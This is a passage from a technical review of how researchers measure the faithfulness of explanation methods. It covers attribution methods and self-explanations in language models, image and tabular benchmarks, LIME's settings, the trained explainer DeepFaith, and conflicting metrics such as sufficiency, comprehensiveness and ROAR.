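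*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduced a method that traces influence from the prompt through the text the model has already written. The researchers added it to five existing attribution methods and tested the results on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used only one kind of test, which was to delete the highest-ranked sentences. The new method improved on the existing ones in every test at every size, by an average of 16 per cent on mathematics problems.

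*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) extended a comparison of explanation methods from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. The larger model showed the same pattern as the smaller ones. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average when the test removed the important words. When the test kept those words and removed others, methods such as attention (which uses the weights that the model gives to earlier words) or Integrated Gradients sometimes did better.

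Both studies rank methods within each model, so they cannot show whether attributions in general become less faithful as models grow. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, used a more absolute standard by comparing attributions with random choices. They kept the fifth of the words that an attribution ranked highest, deleted the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction remained. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of words. The attribution's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats, so 50 per cent is chance.

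They tested attention and gradient attributions on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, giving 56 combinations. In 18 of them the attribution did worse than random, and 14 of those used gradients. The problem He and colleagues described therefore also occurs in language models, although here a win rate below 50 per cent may reflect a bad attribution, the effect of deletion, or both.

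Model size did not predict the win rates. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did no better with attention than the smaller Llama 3.2 on any of the four datasets, and with gradients it did better on two and worse on two. Its gradient attributions had a win rate of 97.2 per cent on one dataset, the highest in the study, and 42.2 per cent on another. The data evidently mattered a great deal. The study does not isolate the effect of size, because the seven models mostly come from different families and also differ in training.

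### Do larger models explain themselves better?

A language model can also explain its own answer in writing. No outside procedure computes this self-explanation, so it is not post-hoc in the sense used so far, but researchers can still check it against the model's behaviour. They have tested self-explanations over a much wider range of model sizes than they have attributions.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied 75 models from 13 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the new word. In one case, a text described people outside and entering a building, and the model had to decide whether the text implied that an older man was outdoors. Changing "the building" to "the greyish building"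 moved a 72-billion-parameter model from 99.8 per cent confidence in "neutral" to 93.8 per cent confidence in "entailment", but its explanation did not mention the added word.

A model could avoid all such omissions by repeating the whole question, so Siegel and colleagues also count how often explanations mention words that made no difference. They ask for explanations of five lengths and combine the results into a score that is 0.5 if the mentions carry no information and 1 if they perfectly separate the words that mattered from those that did not. Within each family, larger models scored higher. Faithfulness also rose with task accuracy.

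Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, where an accurate model has little reason to hide how it reached its answer. They warn that the trend may not hold where a faithful explanation would reveal something people disapprove of.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would reverse their own classification of it. They then gave each edited text back to the model that had edited it and counted how often its answer changed. The share of changed answers rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The table shows the results for film reviews with the simplest prompt.

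| Llama 3 | Answers that changed | Qwen 2.5 | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 3% | 1.5B | 17% |
| 3B | 44% | 3B | 22% |
| 8B | 80% | 7B | 65% |
| 70B | 82% | 14B | 81% |
| | | 32B | 92% |
| | | 72B | 94% |

Most of the gain came before the largest sizes. Increasing Llama from 1 to 8 billion parameters added 77 points, while increasing it from 8 to 70 billion added 2 or 3. When the model made the edit in the same conversation as its first answer, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored slightly higher than the 70-billion one, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 93.5 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the 72-billion one.

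The test may also measure competence more than self-knowledge. Changing "dull" to "engaging" reverses the sentiment of a review for almost any competent reader. A model that can write such an edit and classify the result correctly will pass, even if it has no information about how it reached its first answer. A very small model may fail because it cannot follow the instructions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried to avoid tests that capable models pass automatically. They gave 18 models questions based on real records, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model then predicted how the first would answer for a similar patient, once without seeing its explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

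(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For the largest Qwen 3 model, explanations raised the accuracy of these predictions from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent. Calculated from unrounded figures, the gain was 10.3 points, or 35.6 per cent of the 28.8 points possible. The table gives the scores for five model families, each listed from smallest to largest, by tier where the developer does not publish sizes.

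| Family | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | 11.0, 15.8, 24.2, 29.2, 33.9, 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 17.5, 36.5, 33.7, 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | nano, mini, 5.2 | 32.8, 34.3, 34.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 26.8, 33.8, 28.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash, Pro | 30.8, 28.4 |

Faithfulness rose steadily with size in Qwen 3, levelled off after 4 billion parameters in Gemma 3, and showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly but that size matters little beyond a modest level of ability, which would fit the flattening in Kalyvas and colleagues' results. Mayne and colleagues also cite one earlier study that found mixed effects of size and another that found larger models less faithful.

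The type of question could matter more than model size. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 33.7 per cent across all seven datasets, but −30.4 per cent on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The negative score means that its explanations made the predictions worse.

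## Comparisons of methods across many models and datasets

A comparison on one model and one dataset shows only which explanation method was most faithful in that setting. Researchers therefore test the same methods on many combinations of model and dataset to see whether the ranking of methods changes. Two large benchmarks from 2024 did this for image classifiers and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

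### Whether rankings carry over

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, compared eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets of satellite images, food, scenes and general photographs. For each of 13 pairs of network and dataset, they removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measured how fast the network's accuracy fell. This gave 26 test cases, each with its own ranking of the eight methods.

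The rankings often changed. Duan and colleagues called two rankings strongly correlated if their rank correlation was above 0.8. When only the network changed, 2 of 18 comparisons met this standard, and when only the dataset changed, 5 of 18 met it. None of the nine comparisons between the two removal orders met it. But the ranking hardly changed between copies of one network saved at different points in training.

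A threshold of 0.8 is demanding for eight methods. Swapping only the methods in first and fourth place lowers the correlation to 0.79. The benchmark's overall leaderboard suggests more consistency. The difference between two methods' scores there is roughly the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other in a test case. Gradient × Input scored 2.32, Integrated Gradients 2.07, DeepLIFT 1.08 and the plain gradient −0.05. Integrated Gradients therefore beat the plain gradient in about nine cases out of ten, although it was nearly level with Gradient × Input. But every test case involves removing pixels, and removal tests tend to favour methods that report contributions, as the top three all do.

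In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that the rankings of explanation methods differed little between datasets or network architectures within one type of data. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its variants, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs different rules for different architectures. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods and 20 metrics, 11 of them for faithfulness. It uses images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (objects represented as sets of points in space), with three datasets and three architectures for each, making 7,560 combinations in all.

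The choice of metrics probably explains part of the conflict. Klein and colleagues used 11 faithfulness metrics, whereas each of Duan and colleagues' rankings came from a single removal test. A ranking based on many tests should be steadier.

LATEC's rankings changed between types of data. The table shows each method's median rank across the faithfulness metrics, where 1 is best. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines.

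| Method | Images (of 17) | Scans (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| LIME | 16 | 9 | 6 |

LIME's rank changed the most between types of data. By mean rather than median rank, it was the worst of all 17 methods on images and the best of all 14 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and Kernel SHAP for high-dimensional data, where both depend heavily on how the user divides the input into patches. They recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice and describe it as consistently among the top methods for faithfulness and robustness. The faithfulness ranks support this for images but not for point clouds, where its median rank was ninth.

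The middle column deserves less trust than the other two. On the scans, three of the 11 faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods identically, and much of that ranking matches the order in which the published table lists the methods. Tied or missing scores could produce this pattern. Without those three metrics, LIME's median rank worsens from 9 to 12.5, which fits Klein and colleagues' advice better. LATEC compares methods only with one another, so a method could rank first and still be unfaithful.

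Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite both benchmarks as evidence that rankings are unstable, although LATEC found them fairly stable within a type of data. In their own experiment, they tested whether the choice of method changes which model looks better. They trained three networks on chest X-rays and measured how much each network's heatmaps from before fine-tuning overlapped with those from after, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps, with an overlap of 0.78 against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led InceptionV3 by 0.69 to 0.64. ResNet50V2 came last with both methods, so the reversal affected only the top two. The experiment measured stability rather than faithfulness, and because fine-tuning changes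 the network, a faithful heatmap may have to change too.

### Many accurate models of the same data

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) is a comparable benchmark for tabular data, with six methods, 11 metrics, eight datasets and 16 models, all neural networks or logistic regressions. One dataset is synthetic, designed to address the objection that a model may not learn the rule researchers built into the data. Its data form well-separated clusters, each with its own relevant features, and the features within a cluster are independent. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any accurate model trained on these data will rely on the intended features.

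On real tabular data, the differences between methods can be very small. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared five methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, by removing the features each ranked highest and retraining the model. On the Adult and Credit datasets, the gap between one method and the next was about 0.007 on a score of around 0.4, too small to give any method a meaningful lead. This test may be too coarse to separate the methods, because it averages each method's explanations into one ranking of the features for the whole dataset.

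Benchmarks usually test explanation methods on one trained model for each pairing of architecture and dataset, but many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, examined such models on two datasets. California Housing has 20,640 records with eight features for predicting house prices, and Wine Quality has 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements for predicting a taster's score. For each dataset, they trained 85 models from six families, including linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks, and kept every model whose squared error was within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 models for housing and 27 for wine.

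They then explained 50 predictions from each model with SHAP and LIME. To test an explanation, they raised each feature by the same amount, measured how much the prediction changed, and calculated the rank correlation between these changes and the attributions. They also counted how often the top-ranked feature changed the prediction no more than the bottom-ranked one.

| Measure | SHAP, housing | LIME, housing | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
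|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Top feature moved the prediction no more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Pairs of models with different top features | 10% | 3% | 12% | under 1% |

The dataset mattered much more than the method. The rank correlation was 0.34 lower on wine than on housing for SHAP and 0.40 lower for LIME, while the two methods differed by 0.09 on housing and 0.02 on wine. The choice among near-equal models made a moderate difference. SHAP's correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.66 across the housing models and from 0.20 to 0.35 across the wine models.

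Spieker and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the wine dataset to its 11 correlated features. However, the types of model also differed: all 16 housing models were boosted trees, while 16 of the 27 wine models were random forests or a closely related type. The dataset may therefore not account for the whole drop.

The test also measures sensitivity, which puts SHAP at a disadvantage, so LIME's small lead is weak evidence that it described these models better.

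LIME gave nearly all the wine models the same top feature, although the models came from two different families. Spieker and colleagues leave open whether one feature really dominates in every model or LIME smooths over real differences between them. SHAP more often gave two models different top features. In about 70 per cent of those cases, the models did not differ in sensitivity in the way the explanations implied, and Spieker and colleagues suspect that such disagreements often come from the explanation method. But SHAP values are not meant to measure sensitivity, so this test cannot establish whether the method caused the disagreements.

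Equally good models often seem to disagree about which features matter most. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. The models for each dataset differed only in their random seed. In 52 of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in importance more than 10 per cent of the time. Each explanation could still be faithful to its own model, but a benchmark that trains one model per dataset may report a result that would change with another random seed.

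### Detectors of insecure code

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared explanation methods on neural networks that look for security flaws in software. Four of the networks represent a program as a graph, with statements or other pieces of code as nodes, and three take it as a sequence of symbols. The code came from SARD, a public collection of test programs with known flaws, and the Fan dataset, which contains real flaws from open-source projects. The researchers removed the parts of the code that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much the predicted probability of a flaw fell.

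On the graph networks, a single method's scores changed with both the network and the dataset. GNNExplainer, which learns which graph connections a prediction depends on, had the best score on SARD for the detector IVDetect but did worse on another detector, Devign. DeepLIFT was best for DeepWuKong and Reveal. On SARD, removing more nodes usually increased the effect, but this was not always true on the Fan dataset.

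The networks that read code as a sequence show a different pattern. The table gives the average fall in probability after removing the seven highest-ranked symbols.

| Method | TokenLSTM, SARD | TokenLSTM, Fan | SySeVR, SARD | SySeVR, Fan | VulDeePecker, SARD | VulDeePecker, Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
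| Gradient × Input | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Random choice | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise how much these scores vary, and changing the dataset reduced LIME's score for SySeVR from 0.86 to 0.22. But the order of the methods varied much less. In all six columns, LIME was first or within 0.02 of first, and DeepLIFT was last or tied for last. LIME is therefore a reasonable first choice for these three detectors, at least if removing symbols is the test that matters. This advice would not help with the graph networks, where Cheng and colleagues did not test LIME and DeepLIFT was the best method for two detectors.

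The drop between datasets also may not mean that the explanations were less faithful. All the detectors were much less accurate on the Fan dataset than on SARD. A network that relies on weak clues spread over many symbols would lose little confidence when seven of them are removed, even if the explanation had included the seven most important ones.

### The settings of LIME

LIME's results depend on the surrogate it fits and on how it samples altered inputs, though benchmarks usually treat it as a single method. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene varied both in *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*. They trained a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and a nearest-neighbour model to recognise attacks in network traffic records. They then ran LIME with five sampling distributions and three surrogates: ridge regression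 (LIME's default linear model), a decision tree and a random forest. They generated each explanation 30 times, using 5,000 altered inputs each time.

Fidelity was measured by the surrogate's R² on the classifier's output. With Gaussian samples, ridge regression had an R² of 0.047 for XGBoost, so it missed more than 95 per cent of the variation, and a user would learn almost nothing about the classifier from its coefficients. Changing only the surrogate, from ridge regression to a decision tree, raised R² to about 1.0, the maximum.

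The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decision tree with no size limit can memorise the samples it learns from. If every altered input is different, the tree can give each one its own leaf and reach an R² of 1 even when the outputs are random numbers. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene do not describe testing the surrogate on unseen samples, which Han and colleagues recommended. The random-forest surrogate's R² dropped to about 0.85 in some Gaussian settings, which is consistent with the single tree having memorised its samples. A forest usually memorises less exactly because each of its trees learns from a different random sample.

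A tree surrogate also gives a different kind of explanation from a linear surrogate, which assigns each feature a signed coefficient. A large tree produces a long list of rules that may be as hard to follow as the original classifier. The importance scores usually taken from a tree do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

The sampling distribution affected how consistent the explanations were. The researchers compared the ten highest-ranked features across repeated runs, scoring identical sets 1 and sets with no features in common 0. With a decision-tree surrogate, this score reached 0.99 for the nearest-neighbour classifier when the samples came from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few very large ones. It was 0.71 for the decision-tree classifier with Gaussian samples. Each distribution covers a different neighbourhood, so an explanation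 with a higher R² under one distribution would not necessarily be better under another.

The study explained only three records, one from each of three classes, so its averages may not hold for other traffic. It is still a reason to treat benchmark results for LIME as results for one configuration of the method. Klein and colleagues chose settings by eye for each dataset, then varied them for their five highest-ranked methods and found the results robust. LIME's low rank on images could be more sensitive to its settings, since they say it depends on patches that are slow to tune.

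### An explainer trained on the test

DeepFaith, a network that Guo and colleagues trained to produce explanations, is the strongest evidence against the claim that no method is best in every setting. It ranked first or tied for first on all 12 of their tasks. The first of its two training stages relies on the methods it was later compared with.

Guo and colleagues run existing methods on a large set of inputs (14 methods and 20,000 photographs for one image task). They delete explanations that nearly duplicate another for the same input. They score the rest on ten faithfulness metrics and discard any explanation that falls in the lowest part of the range on any metric (the lowest 13 or 14 per cent for images). DeepFaith first learns to imitate the remaining explanations.

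Training then shifts gradually to a second goal. For many groups I of features, it compares the sum of the scores in the group with the change in the model's output when those features are removed:

correlation between Σ sᵢ over i in I, and f(x) − f(x without I).

For the earlier two-feature model, 2·x₁ + x₂, at the input (0.5, 4), setting x₁, x₂ or both to zero lowers the output by 1, 4 and 5 respectively. The scores (1, 4) have sums equal to these changes, so the correlation is perfect. The gradient's scores (2, 1) have sums of 2, 1 and 3, and their correlation with the changes is only 0.24.

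After training, DeepFaith produces an explanation in a single pass without running the model it explains. For one image network, this took 3 milliseconds, compared with 121 for LIME. For each task, the table shows the average rank of DeepFaith and of the best existing method over the ten metrics. DeiT is a vision transformer.

| Data | Model | DeepFaith | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | DeiT | 3.4 | Kernel SHAP, 4.2 |
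| Retinal scans | EfficientNet | 2.9 | Layer-wise relevance propagation, 4.5 |
| Retinal scans | ResNet | 4.1 | Integrated Gradients, 4.8 |
| Photographs | DeiT | 4.4 | Grad-CAM++, 4.9 |
| Photographs | EfficientNet | 4.4 | Layer-wise relevance propagation, 5.0 |
| Photographs | ResNet | 3.3 | Layer-wise relevance propagation, 4.5 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 2.3 | Integrated Gradients, 3.3 |
| Film reviews | Transformer | 2.1 | Occlusion, 3.6 |
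| News articles | LSTM | 2.9 | Occlusion and Gradient SHAP, 2.9 |
| News articles | Transformer | 2.7 | Occlusion, 2.7 |
| Health survey | Small network | 1.8 | Integrated Gradients and plain gradient, 2.8 |
| Wholesale customers | Small network | 1.8 | DeepLIFT, 2.3 |

If DeepFaith is excluded, this table suggests that no method is best overall. Eight of the other methods are best or tied for best on at least one task, and none leads on more than three. Kernel SHAP's average rank on the retinal scans was 4.2 for DeiT and 12.1 for ResNet, but it used very few samples, which may have made its results erratic.

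An average rank of 3.4 also means that other methods often did better. On the retinal scans with DeiT, DeepFaith was first on only one of the ten metrics. Kernel SHAP beat it on six of the ten but did badly enough on some of the others to end up with a worse average rank. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether a user counts head-to-head wins or averages ranks. The same check isn't possible for photographs with DeiT, because the paper's table for that task repeats the numbers for retinal scans with EfficientNet.

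Training a method on the criterion used to evaluate it can be legitimate. Kernel SHAP also computes its scores by fitting the effects of removing features. A method that learns to predict these effects is a sensible choice for a user who wants to know them, and a good result on new inputs shows that the learning worked. That result does not show that DeepFaith would also do well on a different question, such as how the output responds to small changes in the input.

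The second goal was not enough by itself. On photographs with DeiT, one metric that correlates scores with removal effects was 0.447 after full training, 0.364 after imitation alone and −0.051 after training on the second goal alone. Much of DeepFaith's success therefore comes from combining existing explanations that had already passed the ten metrics. If those metrics share a flaw, such as rewarding an explanation when removing the parts it highlights damages the image in a way that confuses the network, DeepFaith will learn the flaw too and score higher because of it.

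DeepFaith is fast because it uses only the input, but that also means it would keep giving the old explanations if a developer retrained the model without updating DeepFaith. The methods it learned from would have to run the new model, so their explanations could reflect the change.

DeepFaith's wins all come from one family of tests, as does SHAP's unbroken lead over LIME on strings generated from a grammar. Testing the methods on a transparent model would provide a more independent check.

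## How the choice of faithfulness metric changes the verdict

The scoring rule can change a result even when researchers know the correct answer, as it did for SHAP's recall on the Adult Income trees. So when explanations seem less faithful on one model or dataset than another, part of the difference may come from the metric.

### Three metrics on a four-feature model

Let s(x) be the score, such as a probability, that a model gives to the class it predicts for input x. Suppose an explanation names a set R of important features, often the ones with the highest attributions. Two common metrics test this set by deleting features:

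sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the features in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the features in R)

A faithful explanation should have a low sufficiency score, meaning that the named features are enough to preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the prediction changes sharply without them.

Infidelity tests the attributions themselves, written as a list of numbers φ:

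infidelity = average of [ φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]²

Here, I is a random change that the test subtracts from the input, φ·I is the fall in score that the attributions predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual fall. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if an input has both features A and B, or both C and D, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain has all four features, and an explanation may name two of them.

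| Named pair | Output with only that pair | Sufficiency (low is good) | Output without that pair | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 1, since A and B are both present | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1, since C and D remain | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| {A, C} | 0, since neither combination is complete | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0, since only B and D remain | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The set {A, B} gets the best possible score on sufficiency and the worst on comprehensiveness, and {A, C} gets the reverse. These scores are correct, because A and B are enough to produce a "yes", and removing A and C is enough to prevent one. No pair scores well on both metrics. The set {A, B, C} does, but it leaves out D, which plays the same role in the model as the other three.

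Infidelity gives another result, which depends on I. If the test deletes one feature at a time, the output never changes, because one combination always remains intact, so the best attributions are 0 for every feature. If the test deletes two features at random, the output changes in four of the six possible cases, and the best attributions are 1/3 for every feature. Attributions of 0 have an infidelity of 0 in the single-deletion test and 0.67 in the double-deletion test. Attributions of 1/3 have infidelities of 0.11 and 0.22, so which explanation scores better depends on the test.

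Sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict here because the features interact. In the earlier model 2·x₁ + x₂, where the two features contribute 1 and 4, naming x₂ gives a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 4, while naming x₁ gives 4 and 1, so x₂ does better on both metrics. The metrics must agree whenever the score is a sum of separate contributions, or rises with such a sum as in logistic regression. They can disagree in more cases when a model has more interactions, and a study that compares a simple model with a complex one could mistake this for a decline in explanation quality.

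### What a metric takes an explanation to claim

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega prove that any two of these three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their example, the score is 20 when all four features are present, and removing each feature alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three lists of attributions, and for each list the set R is the two features with the highest attributions.

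| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The attributions in the top row match every single-feature effect exactly, but the two features they rank highest produce a score of only 1 out of 20 by themselves.

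According to Shanklin and colleagues, metrics differ in which inputs they compare, what they count as success and how they combine the results. Sufficiency compares x with an input that keeps only R and counts an unchanged score as success. Comprehensiveness compares x with an input that lacks R and counts a lower score as success. Infidelity compares x with many altered inputs, counts accurate predictions as success and averages the squared errors. Faithfulness correlation measures only whether the predicted and actual changes rise and fall together. For the two-feature model, attributions of (10, 40) would get a perfect correlation, although every change they predict is ten times too large.

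Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of such disagreement. Researchers may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, make a shared idea precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. They argue that the second is the main source. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate, but a list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that these features are enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on them. They therefore call faithfulness an incompletely specified requirement, and they want anyone who chooses a metric to justify the choice by what the explanation is for, which rules govern it and whose interests it serves. They work through the example of notices that explain why a lender refused credit.

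The right faithfulness metric can depend on how an explanation will be used. Suppose the four-feature model's "yes" flags a payment as suspicious. An investigator who has to justify the flag needs features that are enough to trigger it, such as {A, B}, so sufficiency is the right test. A customer who wants the next payment to go through needs to know which changes would prevent a flag, such as removing A and C, so the explanation should be tested for comprehensiveness.

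The argument is convincing for conflicts like this one, but it does not rule out the other two sources. Shanklin and colleagues only admit metrics that compare a fixed model's scores on different inputs, so it is unsurprising that the metrics they examine share a standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the steps inside a network would reject that standard, and the dispute would be about the idea of faithfulness itself. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that metrics differ in more than their errors, because their framework reproduces each metric's formula exactly. But a metric can follow its formula exactly and still measure something its designers did not intend, such as a network's reaction to a damaged image.

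### Inputs the model has never seen

Deleting features can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data, which is probably why random deletion beat real explanations in He and colleagues' tests.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall when a network is tested on altered images unlike those it was trained on. They took a ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never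 seen such images.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The further accuracy falls, the better the explanation scores. They applied ROAR to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three sets of photographs, training five networks for each setting. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did no better than a random ranking, and ordinary SmoothGrad was often worse than the method it was meant to improve. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

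Retraining removes much of the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but the model being tested is then different from the one the explanation describes. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are identical in the data and the original model uses only x₁. A faithful explanation identifies x₁. ROAR deletes it, the new model learns to use x₂ instead, and accuracy does not change. The explanation therefore gets the same score as one that identifies an irrelevant feature. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend removing features in several stages, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed. That would reveal the redundancy, but not which copy the original model used.

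Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration of ROAR illustrates a related weakness. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which were related to the label, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those 12, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they reached the four informative features. They conclude that ROAR correctly exposed the worst possible ranking. But the 12 features contained noise that also affected the informative four, so a linear model would generally use them to cancel that noise. They were suppressor variables, like the patient's sex in the blood marker example. The ranking may therefore partly reflect which features the model used, even though it put features unrelated to the label first.

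### How blurring improves a ROAR score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that an explanation's shape can also improve its ROAR score. They blurred the heatmaps from several methods before running the test. The blurring used no information about the network or the image, so it could not add any about how the network works, yet scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blurring and 74 of 81 with another. The results were similar for ROAD, a later test designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems.

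ROAR may still be right to rank the blurred maps higher, even though blurring adds no information. Blurring could improve a noisy map by making the information already in it easier to use. Similarly, reversing a map that ranks every pixel in exactly the wrong order makes it correct without adding information.

Song and colleagues constructed a case with two independent coin tosses, where the label is the result of the first. The original explanation names whichever toss the model reports using. A processed version names the first toss whatever the model does. Removing the first toss always removes the information that determines the label, so the processed explanation gets the better score even though it contains no information about the model.

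They also compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. The table shows the accuracy of networks retrained on the remaining pixels.

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered at random | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither removal uses the network, but the rectangle scores far better. A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but it cannot recover a bird that is entirely covered. This may partly explain why the two SmoothGrad variants did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects. Without retraining, shape seems to have the opposite effect, since scattered specks did more damage than solid patches in He and colleagues' deletion test. Switching between the two tests may therefore change the ranking of methods even if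 their explanations are equally faithful.

### How consistent the scores are

A metric should also give consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this with methods that psychologists use to check whether examiners agree. They treated each image as an examiner and checked whether the explanation methods ranked in the same order from image to image. The network was a convolutional classifier with 86 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the images were the dataset's 10,000 test photographs. They compared the gradient, Gradient × Input, a version of SHAP for deep networks, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the layers), and an edge detector that does not use the network.

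Agreement between images is measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods identically and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Two of the metrics delete up to 100 pixels, one starting with the most important and the other with the least, and average the fall in the network's score. The third metric correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone.

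| Metric | Average colour, edge detector included | Average colour, edge detector excluded | Random colours, edge detector excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important pixels first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important pixels first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Correlation with single-pixel effects | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, and it depended on including the edge detector, which ranked consistently low across images. The method with the best average score therefore may not give the most faithful explanation of the next image. Low agreement between images does not make a benchmark's overall ranking random, because the averages covered 10,000 images and were precise. Alpha could also be low because different methods really are more faithful on different images, in which case even a perfect metric would have a low alpha.

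Changing the order of deletion nearly reversed the overall ranking. When the test deleted the most important pixels first, Gradient × Input or SHAP came first, depending on the replacement colour. When it deleted the least important pixels first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and Gradient × Input came last. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of a single colour, and filling those areas with the average colour removes little information that the network relies on. The detector can therefore do well on this test even though its scores don't depend on the network.

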